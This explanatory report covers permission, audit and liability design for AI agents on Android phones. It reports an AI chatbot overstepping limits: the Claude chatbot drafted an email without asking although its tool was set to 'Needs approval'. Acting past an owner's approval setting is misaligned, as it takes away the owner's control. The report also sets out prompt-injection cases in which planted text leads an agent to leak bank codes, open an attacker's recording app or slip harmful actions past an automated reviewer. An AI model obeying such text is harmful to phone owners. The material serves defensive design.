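Groschupp and colleagues reduced the number of questions further by requiring much more confidence to allow a request than to refuse it. GPT-4o then decided 64 per cent of cases and never allowed anything the participant had refused, but 29 per cent of its decisions refused something the participant had allowed. The researchers set the confidence thresholds using the same decisions they used to measure the errors, so the results might not hold for new requests.

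A developer would also need a trustworthy measure of the model's confidence. GPT-4o's confidence scores tended to be higher when more participants agreed with its answers, but GPT-4.1's did not, and the researchers could not obtain a confidence score for GPT-5.

A request can also be risky even when the reviewer is confident about the answer. A reviewer might estimate a 99 per cent chance that the owner wants to share her bank login, but if that is wrong, she could lose everything in the account. The enforcement point should therefore first use fixed rules to sort requests by the harm they could do, and let the reviewer decide only the minor ones. Where Android offers one-time access, as it does for location, the camera and the microphone, the reviewer should choose it so that a mistaken approval does not last.

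Anthropic already uses a similar arrangement in Claude Code. The agent can read files and edit those inside the current project without review, while a separate model checks riskier actions, such as most shell commands. A quick first check blocks 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second check reconsiders everything the first one blocked, which cuts that figure to 0.4 per cent but raises the share of overreaching actions the system misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

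According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. That may be a modest standard, since the company suggests that manual review can become habitual.

The list of actions that skip review can be a weakness. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which the system missed 81 per cent of the risky actions, many of them made through file edits that the reviewer never saw. Because the scenarios were deliberately hard, that figure is a poor guide to the usual error rate. A phone's permission system could still have the same gap. Changing a number in the address book looks like a minor edit, but it could send the owner's next message to an attacker.

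### Whether planted text could mislead the reviewer

A reviewer that reads text from apps or strangers is open to prompt injection, just as the agent is. Groschupp and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer screenshots, app descriptions and ratings to help it judge a request. App developers write the descriptions and could falsely claim that an app needs the owner's location at all times. The researchers assumed that apps would not try to trick the model, so they did not measure how often such a claim would work.

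Wu and colleagues also leave the secure use of their model to later work. They argue that the recommendations drawn from similar people offer some protection, because they depend on a standard label for the data, such as "passport number", rather than on how a tool words its request. But some part of the system has to choose the label, and an attacker might influence that choice. The recommendations also cannot cover a kind of data that nobody has been asked about.

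Hiding untrusted text from the reviewer is a stronger defence, and Claude Code's reviewer never sees the files and web pages the agent has read. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website, the reviewer does not see the instruction, but it can see that the agent is about to send the passwords and that the user did not ask for this.

The reviewer then cannot check where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The company acknowledges that if planted text takes over the agent, it may still get a harmful action past the reviewer.

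On a phone, a compromised agent could do this by making a harmful request look like part of the task. Suppose the owner asks the agent to record a voice note, and a planted message leads it to open an attacker's recording app that is already on the phone. The app requests microphone access. The reviewer never received the planted message, but it still allows access because the owner asked for a recording and a recording app needs the microphone. A fixed rule could prevent this by sending the request to the owner whenever she has not used the app before.

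Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. They warn that attackers can adapt to a model that checks another model's actions, and they favour enforcement by ordinary code because its results are more predictable. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules without relying on a model's judgement. Code enforcement is compatible with the prediction approach that Roesner studied with Wu, since a model can suggest a decision while ordinary code limits what it may allow.

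Letting a reviewer tighten the owner's rules is safer than letting it loosen them. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email worded like a prompt injection, it refused. The refusal was inconvenient but gave the agent no extra access. The Claude chatbot, however, loosened the owner's rule. With its email tool set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the only way to prevent this was to block the tool completely.

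OpenAI's Codex leaves its automated reviewer off by default, but turning it on applies it to every tool in the session. A phone should offer a finer choice, so that the owner could let a reviewer answer requests for her photos while she still answers those for her location. She also needs a way to correct what the reviewer has learned. Two of the systems in the survey update their rules from the user's decisions and offer no way to reverse an update, so one careless "allow" could affect every later request like it.

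## Audit logs and recovery after a bad action

Some harmful actions will get past both the phone's owner and any automated reviewer. An audit log helps the owner find them afterwards and repair some of the damage, but it cannot stop the first one. How much it helps depends on what each entry contains, who writes it, and how soon somebody checks the log.

Google has announced an activity history for Android that would show which assistants were active in the past day and which apps they used. As Google describes it, the history would not show whether an assistant read a message or sent one.

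### What a log can and cannot do

Suppose a planted message leads an agent to change the delivery address in a shopping app. Without a log, the owner may notice only when a parcel fails to arrive, and she may blame the shop. With a good log, she can see that the agent changed the address on Tuesday afternoon, just after it read a text from an unknown number. The entry also includes the old address, so she can restore it.

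Other harm is done as soon as the agent acts. If it forwards a bank security code, a thief can use the code within a minute or two. The owner can use the log to find out which account to secure, but she cannot get the code back. The log is also unlikely to deter the thief, who may be in another country.

Saltzer and Schroeder discussed "compromise recording" in 1975, the idea that reliably recording a breach might take the place of preventing it. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on it, partly because a clever intruder can undo the records of the intrusion. A phone agent's log therefore needs protection against tampering.

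### The fields of a useful entry

A log entry should let someone who wasn't watching reconstruct the action. The table shows a complete entry, with invented details, for the message to Anna about the late dinner.

| Field | Entry | What it helps the owner check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 12, 2026, 18:42:06 | The order of events, and matching bank or message records |
| Agent | Her assistant, version 4.2, signature verified | Which agent acted, or whether she did it herself |
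| App | Messages | Where to look for the effect |
| Operation and arguments | Send message; to Anna, 555-0142; "Running half an hour late, sorry!" | Exactly what the agent did |
| Request served | "Tell Anna I'm running late and move our dinner by half an hour", spoken at 18:41:40 | Whether the action fits what she asked |
| Content that prompted it | Last ten messages in the chat with Anna, read at 18:41:52 | Where planted text could have come from |
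| Policy decision | Confirmation required, because the agent wrote the text | Which rule applied, and whether to tighten it |
| Confirmation | Number and full text shown; approved by fingerprint at 18:42:04 | What she agreed to |
| Result | Sent at 18:42:07; message 8813 | Whether the action took effect, and what to undo |

Without the arguments, this entry would look the same as one for a bank code sent to a thief.

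The content that prompted an action is the hardest log field to fill in. The system can list what the agent read beforehand, but it cannot tell which sentence led to the action. If the agent had just read forty emails, the owner might have to check all forty. Díaz and colleagues would also record the agent's reasoning, which may help explain an honest mistake. The log should label that reasoning as the agent's own account, because it may be wrong or deliberately misleading.

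The log should include actions that the enforcement point blocked. A blocked attempt to forward the whole inbox does the owner no harm, but it may be the earliest sign that somebody has compromised the agent.

### Why the system should write the log

A compromised agent that writes its own log can leave out a theft or describe it as a message to Anna. It is better for the enforcement point to write the log, because it handles the actual call and runs code the agent cannot change.

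Android's source code takes this approach for AppFunctions. In MingWei's *Record AppFunction access after execution*, a system service adds a record to a database after each function call, whether the call succeeds or fails. The database, which Liao added in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, has columns for the agent, app, time and duration. It also has columns for the kind of interaction that led to the call, an identifier that groups related calls, and a link to the owner's request. This is development code, so released phones may behave differently.

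The agent supplies the details about the interaction, the grouping and the link. It can leave them out, and the recording code copies whatever it provides. The link opens a screen in the agent's own app, so what the owner sees depends on that app. If the system saved its own copy of the owner's words, that would be stronger evidence. Some of this design has reached the published developer tools, since Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.ExecuteAppFunctionRequest* (2026) lists an attribution object among the additions in version 37.

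If an agent logs an action only after it finishes, and the phone restarts halfway through a payment, the money may leave the account with no record. A safer design would have the agent write one entry before the action and another with the result, and refuse to act if it cannot write the first. But the agent would then stop working whenever the phone's storage was full.

The time recorded in each log entry also needs care. An early version of Android's code took it from a counter that starts again whenever the phone restarts, which would make entries hard to match to a bank statement. Liao's *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider* later added the actual date and time to each request.

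The owner still has to trust whoever built the system. Google says key parts of its AI security architecture are open source and that outside experts audit them. This helps people check Google's code, but it would not by itself reveal changes another phone maker made.

A record of function calls also misses anything the agent does by tapping the screen. The messaging app treats the agent's tap as the owner's and lists the message as sent by her. A payment the agent makes this way reaches her bank from her usual phone and login, so she would struggle to prove that she didn't make it herself. A dishonest owner could also blame the agent for a payment she did make.

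To distinguish the agent's taps from the owner's, the system has to label each simulated tap with the agent and session when it creates the tap. This is feasible when the agent has its own virtual touchscreen, as in Android's Computer Control, but much harder when the agent sends commands through the same shell that the owner uses. Each log entry also needs a screenshot, because someone reading the log a week later will learn little from coordinates alone.

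### Making changes to the log visible

An attacker who gains control of the phone may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns text of any length into a short value that changes unpredictably if the text changes. The hash stored with each entry also depends on the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) + entry *i*)

Here the plus sign means joining two pieces of text, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value.

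A toy function that joins the digits, divides the resulting number by 97, and keeps the remainder can show how this works. In this example, the entries are payments of $31, $45 and $12, and the starting value is 00. The last two columns show the calculation after an attacker changes the second payment to $20.

| Entry | Original payment | Joined digits | Hash | Joined digits after the change | Hash after the change |
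|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31 | 0031 | 31 | 0031 | 31 |
| 2 | $45 | 3145 | 41 | 3120 | 16 |
| 3 | $12 | 4112 | 38 | 1612 | 60 |

If the attacker changes only the payment, anyone who recalculates the hash gets 16 and finds 41 in the log. If the attacker replaces the 41 with 16, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the log still has 38. The attacker can replace the 38 too, which makes the whole chain consistent again, and then only someone who had kept the original 38 would notice the change.

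Deleting entries from the end of the log takes even less work. If the attacker deletes entry 3, the remaining hashes of 31 and 41 are still correct, and nothing in the log shows that a third entry existed. The phone therefore has to send the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere the attacker does not control, such as the owner's computer or a server. If it does this every ten minutes, an attacker can still remove up to ten minutes of entries unnoticed, so the phone should also send them immediately after any payment.

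Real systems use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The server that holds the copies does not need to see the entries, but it could still test guesses about a short entry, such as a payment to a likely shop, unless the phone mixes a secret random value into each one.

Liao's database has no column for hashes and relies instead on restricting access. An app needs a special permission to read the history, and the same permission to call a method, marked in the code as being for tests, that clears all of it. These restrictions should keep ordinary apps out, but they would not expose an edit by someone who fully controlled the phone. Even a hash chain cannot show that an entry was accurate when the system wrote it.

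### How delay adds to the loss

When a compromised agent spends money at a steady rate, the loss is roughly that rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops it. For example, if the agent starts at nine in the morning and spends $40 every half hour on purchases too small to need confirmation, it will have spent about $1,920 by nine the next morning if nobody stops it.

| Arrangement | Purchases | Loss |
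|---|---|---|
| Owner reads the log after a week | 336 | $13,440 |
| Owner reads the log after 12 hours | 24 | $960 |
| Limit of three purchases in any 24 hours; owner reads the log after a week | 21 | $840 |
| Same limit; owner reads the log after 12 hours | 3 | $120 |
| Alert after each purchase; owner stops the agent after 50 minutes | 2 | $80 |
| Same alert; shop cancels orders placed in the past hour | 2 | $0 |

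The limit works even if nobody is paying attention, which is why it saves so much in the week-long case. It will also block purchases the owner wants on an unusually busy day, such as when she is moving house. The enforcement point could then require her to confirm further purchases.

Alerts save more in this example, but only because the owner reads them. If her agent buys things several times a day, she may start dismissing its alerts as automatically as some people dismiss permission prompts. It would be better to alert her only to unusual events, such as a new payee, a run of similar purchases or a blocked attempt to send data. An agent that operates the screen must not be able to swipe an alert away before she sees it.

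Audit logs and recovery tools don't help much after an agent leaks a secret, because the first leak may do all the damage. For actions that could leak one, money and effort are better spent on narrowing the agent's access and requiring confirmation.

### Revocation and undo

An owner who finds a bad action should stop the agent and withdraw its access before repairing anything, because otherwise it may repeat the action during the repair. She should also save a copy of the log before resetting the phone, since a reset may erase the evidence.

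According to Android Developers, an assistant can cancel a function call that is still running, but a compromised agent has no reason to do so. The owner therefore needs a stop button that works without the agent's cooperation.

Blocking the agent does not undo the changes it made. For example, a rule that forwards the user's email would keep leaking mail after the agent lost access. The user should also clear any planted text from the agent's notes before turning the agent back on. The log should flag every change that outlasts the task so that the user can review each one.

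To make changes reversible, the log should record the previous value, so an entry for a new delivery address should also contain the old one. If the agent changed the same setting several times, the system should reverse the latest change first. It should also check that the current value is still the one the agent set, because the owner may have since corrected it. Ordinary code can do all this from the log, which is safer than asking a possibly compromised agent to undo the changes.

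Some actions cannot be fully undone. Once the recipient has read a message, the phone's owner can only send a correction, and a shop may refuse a return.

### What Android phones offered by December 2026

Android 12 introduced the Privacy Dashboard, a settings page that shows which apps have used sensitive data. In May 2026, Google said it would "soon" add a history of which apps each assistant had used in the last 24 hours. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* (2026) reported that Google had given no release date and suggested, based on Google's wording, that the history might include assistants other than Gemini.

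The reports conflict on whether this history has reached phones. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2 [Gallery]* described an activity monitor "introduced in Android 17", whose name had changed from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". But at the end of August, Mehta and AssembleDebug wrote that the redesigned dashboard was not out yet. Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*, which covers the November update, does not list the history among the new features, nor do the December feature lists from GoogleWatchBlog and ENTER.CO's *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles*. Google may have released part of it without publicizing it, but a working history on ordinary phones remains unconfirmed.

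Mint reports that the stable update added an Agents dashboard to the privacy settings. In the August beta, the page was among the privacy controls but was empty, with a note that it would list "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". Judging by the beta, the dashboard lists agents with access, which may help an owner decide which to remove, but it does not appear to record what they have done.

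Indicators, such as the marker and live view for Gemini's screen automation, show that an agent is running. heise online's *Google introduces Gemini Intelligence for Android* adds that the owner can follow a task in her notifications. Google also promised Android Halo for later in 2026, a status symbol for background agents similar to the existing ones for the camera and microphone, but the November and December reports do not mention it. An indicator can prompt the owner to stop an agent, but it does not help if she looks at the phone an hour later.

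According to Privacy Guides' *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections*, Google developed Intrusion Logging with Amnesty International and Reporters Without Borders so that investigators can examine a phone they suspect has been compromised. The logs might show whether spyware was involved. But an agent that obeys a planted message may use only legitimate apps and permissions, so the phone might show no sign of an intrusion.

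The table sets the fields of a useful entry against Google's planned history and the AppFunctions records in Android's development code.

| Field | Planned assistant history | AppFunctions records |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Activity in the last 24 hours | Yes, with the duration |
| Agent | Yes | Yes |
| App | Yes | Yes |
| Operation and arguments | Not announced | No |
| Request served | Not announced | Optional link, supplied by the agent |
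| Content that prompted it | Not announced | No |
| Policy decision | Not announced | No |
| Confirmation | Not announced | No |
| Result | Not announced | No; successes and failures look alike |

The AppFunctions record of the message to Anna would show that the assistant used the messaging app for about a second at 18:42. It could look identical if the assistant had forwarded a bank code instead. The record would help an owner who knew she had not used the assistant that evening, but not one who had.

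The planned history also covers only one day, so an owner who checks it once a week would miss the other six. A longer history for assistants seems possible, since Android Authority reported during the development of Android 16 that Google was extending the dashboard's history for location, camera and microphone from 24 hours to seven days. MingWei's code keeps AppFunctions records for 30 days, but even that may be too short if the owner first notices an unwanted subscription on a card statement five weeks later.

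### Signed payment mandates

A log on the owner's phone is weak evidence for her bank, because she controls the phone. A payment mandate gives the bank its own evidence. It is a short statement of what the owner has authorised, signed with a cryptographic key that only she can use. Anyone with the matching public key can check that her key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses such mandates.

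The mandate limits the payment as well as recording it. For the dinner booking, it might authorise one deposit of up to $20 to the restaurant before midnight. The agent passes the mandate to the restaurant, and the payment company checks the signature, payee, amount and date. The company would accept a $20 deposit and refuse one of $45. It would also refuse a second payment, provided it keeps a list of used mandates.

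An owner who is present can sign for an exact amount. If she wants the agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, she has to sign conditions in advance, such as two tickets for no more than $150. Broad conditions are weaker evidence that she wanted a particular purchase, because a mandate for household goods up to $500, for example, would cover many purchases she never wanted.

A valid signature proves that the owner's key was used to sign the text, but not that she read it. Like any confirmation, signing should require a fingerprint or PIN on a screen the agent cannot control. If the agent copied the account number from an altered message, the owner's signature would still authorise a payment to the attacker. Liability rules would then determine whether she or the bank bears the loss.

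The log and the mandate are more useful together. The mandate shows the bank what the owner authorised, and the log shows what the agent had read before it asked for her signature. Storing the mandate's number in the log entry would link the two.

### The log as a private record

The entry for one short message contains Anna's number and the owner's words and plans for the evening. After a month, a full log could hold the owner's bank details, medical appointments and movements in one place, where they are easier to search than in the apps they came from. A thief with the unlocked phone or a controlling partner could read it. A compromised agent could too, unless the system lets the agent trigger entries but not read them.

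The log also affects people who never agreed to it. A contact may delete their messages or set them to disappear, but copies in the log would remain.

Google has faced a similar problem with Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that runs features such as Live Caption and Smart Reply. Android 17 QPR2 lets owners log the data that leaves it. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes two settings in the August beta. The limited setting keeps some of the data for up to three days. The detailed setting keeps full raw logs for up to 12 hours, with a warning that they may contain sensitive personal information. Each setting has a 100 MB limit, and owners can download the logs, delete them or turn logging off.

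These logs do not record what an agent does inside apps, but their tradeoff between detail and retention time would also suit an agent's log. At 2 KB per text entry, 200 actions a day would fill about 12 MB in a month. Adding a 200 KB screenshot to every action would use about 40 MB a day and reach Google's 100 MB limit in two and a half days. Screenshots are also the most revealing part of the log, because they capture everything else on the screen.

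| Storage | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone only | No company holds a copy | Lost with the phone; exposed to anyone who controls it |
| Encrypted copy elsewhere, with the owner's key | Survives a lost or wiped phone; the company storing it cannot read it | Unreadable if she loses the key; someone could force her to unlock it |
| Deleted after a short time | Leaves less to steal | No evidence of harm that she discovers late |

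A phone could keep full entries and screenshots for about three days, then reduce each entry to the time, agent, app and operation. It could keep payment records until the owner can no longer dispute the charge, with an encrypted copy in case she loses the phone. These periods would need testing, because nobody has published figures on how quickly owners notice an agent's mistakes.

The system can later delete sensitive text without breaking the hash chain if it hashes the text together with a secret random value and puts only the result in the chain. Once it has erased both the text and the random value, anyone can still check that the remaining entries are complete and in order.

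A button for deleting log entries makes accountability harder, because an intruder with the unlocked phone could press it too. The system should require the owner's PIN for deletion and leave a marker with the date and the number of entries removed. The marker would not reveal what the entries contained, but the owner would know that somebody had erased them.

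## Who sets the limits and who bears the loss

A log can show that an agent paid the wrong account, but not who should have prevented the payment or who must cover the loss. The phone's owner rarely decides either question alone. Several other parties influence what her agent may do, and their interests differ from hers.

| Party | What it controls | What may conflict with the owner's interest |
|---|---|---|
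| Phone maker, or Google as Android's developer | Which agents get system permissions | Its own assistant competes with the others |
| App developer | Which functions an agent can call, and whether the app keeps working while an agent taps | Advertising income, and sometimes an agent of its own |
| Agent company | What the agent attempts, when it asks, and which apps it leaves alone | More access makes its product more useful |
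| Owner | Which agent she uses, and for which apps and tasks | She may approve things without reading them |
| Regulator | What companies may sell, and whom they must let in | Competition rules favour wider access, and security rules favour narrower access |

A phone could let an agent do only what the phone's owner, the app's developer and the operating system all allow. None of the three could then widen the agent's scope alone, but any one of them could reduce it to nothing. A dispute in China over ByteDance's Doubao assistant shows what happens when the app developers haven't agreed.

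### The Doubao phone

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with the Doubao assistant built in. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and was meant for developers and industry professionals, according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). When asked to find the best price for a product, the assistant would search several shopping apps, collect coupons, place the order and leave the payment to the owner, according to HK01's *豆包AI手機遭微信阿里限制？*.

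ByteDance's assistant could operate apps whose developers had not agreed to it, because it had INJECT_EVENTS, the system permission to send taps to any app. One expert told Li and colleagues that the assistant had in effect become part of the operating system.

Within days, people who tried to run WeChat through the assistant saw a warning about an abnormal login environment, and WeChat logged them out. Two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. WeChat, owned by the technology company Tencent, denied taking deliberate action and suggested that its security controls had reacted automatically. That is plausible, since criminals also use simulated taps to operate accounts. Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) also reported restrictions in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's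 game Honor of Kings.

ByteDance replied that the assistant used the permission only with the owner's explicit consent, and that it did not make payments or complete identity checks for her. The company also said it did not store her screen's contents in the cloud or train models on them. These assurances concerned the owner's interests, but the app developers had not consented.

ByteDance soon gave in and stopped the assistant from operating WeChat. It then limited what the assistant could do in financial apps and games, citing security and fairness. In a statement on December 6, it also said it would stop the assistant from claiming rewards that apps offer to human users, according to Tech Edition (2025). Caixin reported that most other phone makers ByteDance approached refused to give it such deep access, partly because they were competitors and partly over data security.

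### Silence as consent

The dispute resumed in September 2026 with a consumer phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. On September 1, China's regulator approved it for use on the country's networks, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on September 14 but offered phone operation only as a beta, according to Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*.

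ByteDance also published a Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets developers refuse the assistant entirely or restrict it by page and action. A developer can stop it from reading sensitive pages, typing, changing settings, posting or deleting. These controls are much finer than a list of allowed apps, but they rely on ByteDance to restrain its own agent.

For 30 days, the assistant would in principle operate an app only if its developer had agreed. 萬 reports in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that ByteDance would then gradually let the assistant operate every app whose developer had not refused, depending on the risk. This would treat developers who had never heard of the protocol as having agreed.

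Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* counted 151 apps whose developers had refused when the period ended on October 14, while 萬 counted 155. Of Yicai Global's 151, 65 were linked to Tencent and 23 to Alibaba. The rest included apps from banks and the three largest telecom operators, as well as the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi.

A week later, the list had grown to 166. ByteDance also restricted the assistant in financial apps, including banking, payment and credit apps, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*. People could still buy a phone that operates apps by itself, but it could not operate many of the apps they used most.

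### App consent and owner delegation

The case for letting an app refuse agents is strongest where a mistake would harm someone other than the phone's owner. A WeChat conversation contains messages from other people who have not agreed to let an agent read them. A game is less fair if some players have software playing for them. A bank may have to refund a fraudulent payment, so it has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using an account.

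Developers also know things about their apps that an outsider doesn't, such as which button charges a saved card at once and which leads to another page. If they can mark the first button as off limits, the agent depends less on interpreting the screen correctly.

The owner also has a strong case, because the phone and the account are hers and she may lawfully take every step herself. If she has difficulty seeing or touching the screen, an agent may be the only practical way to use some apps. A shop that can refuse any agent can also stop her from using one to compare its prices with a competitor's.

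Refusals may protect a company's income as well as its users. Shopping platforms charge sellers for prominent places in search results, and 萬 points out that those places lose value if an agent chooses what to buy. ByteDance sells advertising and runs shopping services itself, so companies that let Doubao in would be helping a competitor. ByteDance's list gives no reasons for the refusals, so an owner cannot tell whether they are for security or commercial reasons.

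The companies that refused Doubao are open to other agents. In June, WeChat began opening its "mini-programs", small apps that run inside it, to AI, and Tencent has worked with phone makers such as Honor on authorised access to some WeChat functions, according to UDN's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. Alibaba's Qwen assistant operates the company's own services through authorised interfaces and keeps a full log, according to UDN's *陸AI代理熱…引爆平台生態戰 App廣告曝光、支付入口等恐被「架空」*. StepFun, a smaller company, has signed agreements with nearly 100 businesses for its agent phone, according to the same report.

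Authorised interfaces are easier to limit and record than taps, so Tencent and Alibaba have a security reason to prefer them. But these interfaces also let each company choose which agents may compete with its own. The same dispute has arisen in the United States, where Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped for users, allegedly in breach of Amazon's terms. Perplexity argued that people have a right to use AI tools independently.

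A reasonable compromise would let app developers block agents from particular actions, such as reading other people's messages or moving money, but require them to apply the same conditions to their own agents. Blocking agents from a whole app would need a stronger justification. The phone's owner should also still be able to use her apps when she isn't using the agent. On September 24, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings had logged them out as they signed in, although ByteDance said its assistant had not operated any Tencent game. The cause remains unconfirmed.

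### What Chinese rules require

On November 6, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice requiring the opposite of ByteDance's default. App stores must have developers declare, with an electronic signature, whether they consent to agents calling their apps. Without that declaration, an agent may not force a call to the app, according to the text in ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. A developer's silence therefore counts as refusal, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

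The notice covers phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent installed, as 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua. It also imposes duties on the companies behind them:

- Manufacturers must have the agent's compatibility with the device tested, and its fraud risks assessed, before the device can connect to China's networks.
- They must send the ministry a plan before adding or upgrading an agent through an online update, and experts must assess the result before the formal launch.
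- Agent developers must manage how their agents use permissions and carry out tasks, and publish a list of compatible devices.
- App stores must not offer an agent for devices it is incompatible with, and must act against agents that have not completed the compatibility checks.

The four sets of duties that ITHome reproduces do not mention accessibility services. The consent rule could still cover an agent that uses one, because it applies to calls to an app rather than to a particular Android permission. It is unclear whether reading an app's screen and tapping its buttons counts as a "call". If it doesn't, the rule would cover agents that use official interfaces but not those that use accessibility services, the method that started the dispute.

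Other Chinese documents carry less legal force. On the day the M153 went on sale, an industry standards committee issued guidelines that bar agents from imitating a user to get past an app's verification. The committee favoured "dual authorisation", meaning consent from both the owner and the app, but acknowledged that a robust system would take time. The national *Implementation Opinions* on agents, issued in May 2026, set out principles and safety requirements, but Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* classes them as a policy document.

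In June, China also published seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and call tools. The market regulator intends to make the standards on identity codes compulsory and is preparing others on audits and transactions, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). On August 12, a cybersecurity standards body closed its consultation on a separate guide to agent interactions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*.

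In November, 20 organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's video service Douyin, launched a voluntary pact on agents. They agreed that users should keep final control over important matters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). A phone owner could reasonably consider a bank transfer important, but the pact gives her no obvious way to enforce it.

### The Digital Markets Act

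The Chinese notice gives app developers a veto over agents. The European Union has instead limited Google's power to keep rival assistants out of Android. Its Digital Markets Act requires certain very large companies to let competitors use the same operating system features as the companies' own services.

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted a binding decision on what Google must do for AI assistants. It covers 11 features, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). A rival assistant must be able to:

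- start from a voice command or a button, as Gemini does
- carry out tasks in and across apps, including long tasks in the background
- use information from apps and the phone's sensors to offer help
- use enough of the phone's hardware and software, including Google's on-device models

The EU has ordered Google to open Android AI features, so a phone's owner could ask another company's assistant to book a taxi or suggest a reply in a chat app. Google must make most of the changes by August 1, 2027, and owners should start to see them that July, according to *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data* (Pala, 2026).

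Google objects that the requirements endanger privacy and security. It warned that giving outside apps deep system permissions would bypass protections built into the phone (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). The concern is legitimate, because planted text could mislead each additional assistant with that access, and some will come from companies with fewer security staff than Google.

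The Commission responds that the decision includes safeguards for privacy, security and device integrity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*. The Act allows Google to take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, if it can justify them. Google also has a commercial reason to object, since Gemini benefits when other assistants can do less.

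Google could give every assistant equal but narrow access by limiting each one to the current task, showing the owner a system-written confirmation before each payment, and logging every call. If Gemini had to follow the same rules, a competitor would find it hard to call them discriminatory. Even under equal rules, Google could inspect and correct Gemini's model but not a rival's. Independent security tests for all assistants might be a proportionate response to that difference.

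Apple instead decided not to offer its new Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 came out, and said the Act would give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device." It had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" to give other assistants the same capabilities safely. The Commission responded that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and had asked for a blanket exemption.

In July, Google said it would keep arguing for a balanced approach but did not announce its next step. It can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a challenge would not automatically suspend the decision. As of December 2026, the main deadline is eight months away, so both sides can only predict how the decision will affect security.

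### When the owner disputes a payment

An unwanted payment can lead to separate disputes with the bank, the shop and the agent company. Google tells owners in its instructions for Gemini that they are responsible for what it does. That wording may help Google if an owner blames it for a bad purchase, but it doesn't determine whether her bank owes her a refund. Under US law on electronic transfers, a consumer cannot sign away her statutory rights in any agreement, including one with Google.

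When an agent makes a payment from someone's phone, the bank's duty to refund it depends mainly on whether the phone's owner authorised it. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after it learns of it. The owner may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody misused her card or login. She bears all of it if she acted fraudulently, or broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence.

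Gross negligence means serious carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card. Whether it includes letting an agent use a banking app is untested. A bank would have a stronger case for gross negligence if its app had told the customer to turn the agent off, as the two Chinese banks' apps did, and she had found a way around the warning.

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority and without benefit to the consumer. If she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days, she loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If she waits more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, she may have no protection for later ones. These limits do not rise if the consumer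 was careless.

Regulation E protects a consumer less when she has given somebody access. If she lends her card to a relative who spends more than she agreed to, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. A bank could argue that an agent is like the relative, but the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. It is unclear how courts will apply the rule to software.

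The table applies these rules to four cases.

| What happened | EU | US bank account |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approved the exact amount and payee | Authorised | Authorised |
| She approved a payment to her plumber, but planted text had supplied the account number | Probably authorised; the bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money | Probably authorised |
| She set a limit of 20, and the agent paid a deposit of 45 without asking | Untested; the bank may argue that giving the agent access was consent | Untested; she may be liable as if a relative had overspent |
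| A compromised agent paid a thief without asking | Good case for a refund, but untested | Arguable, but untested |

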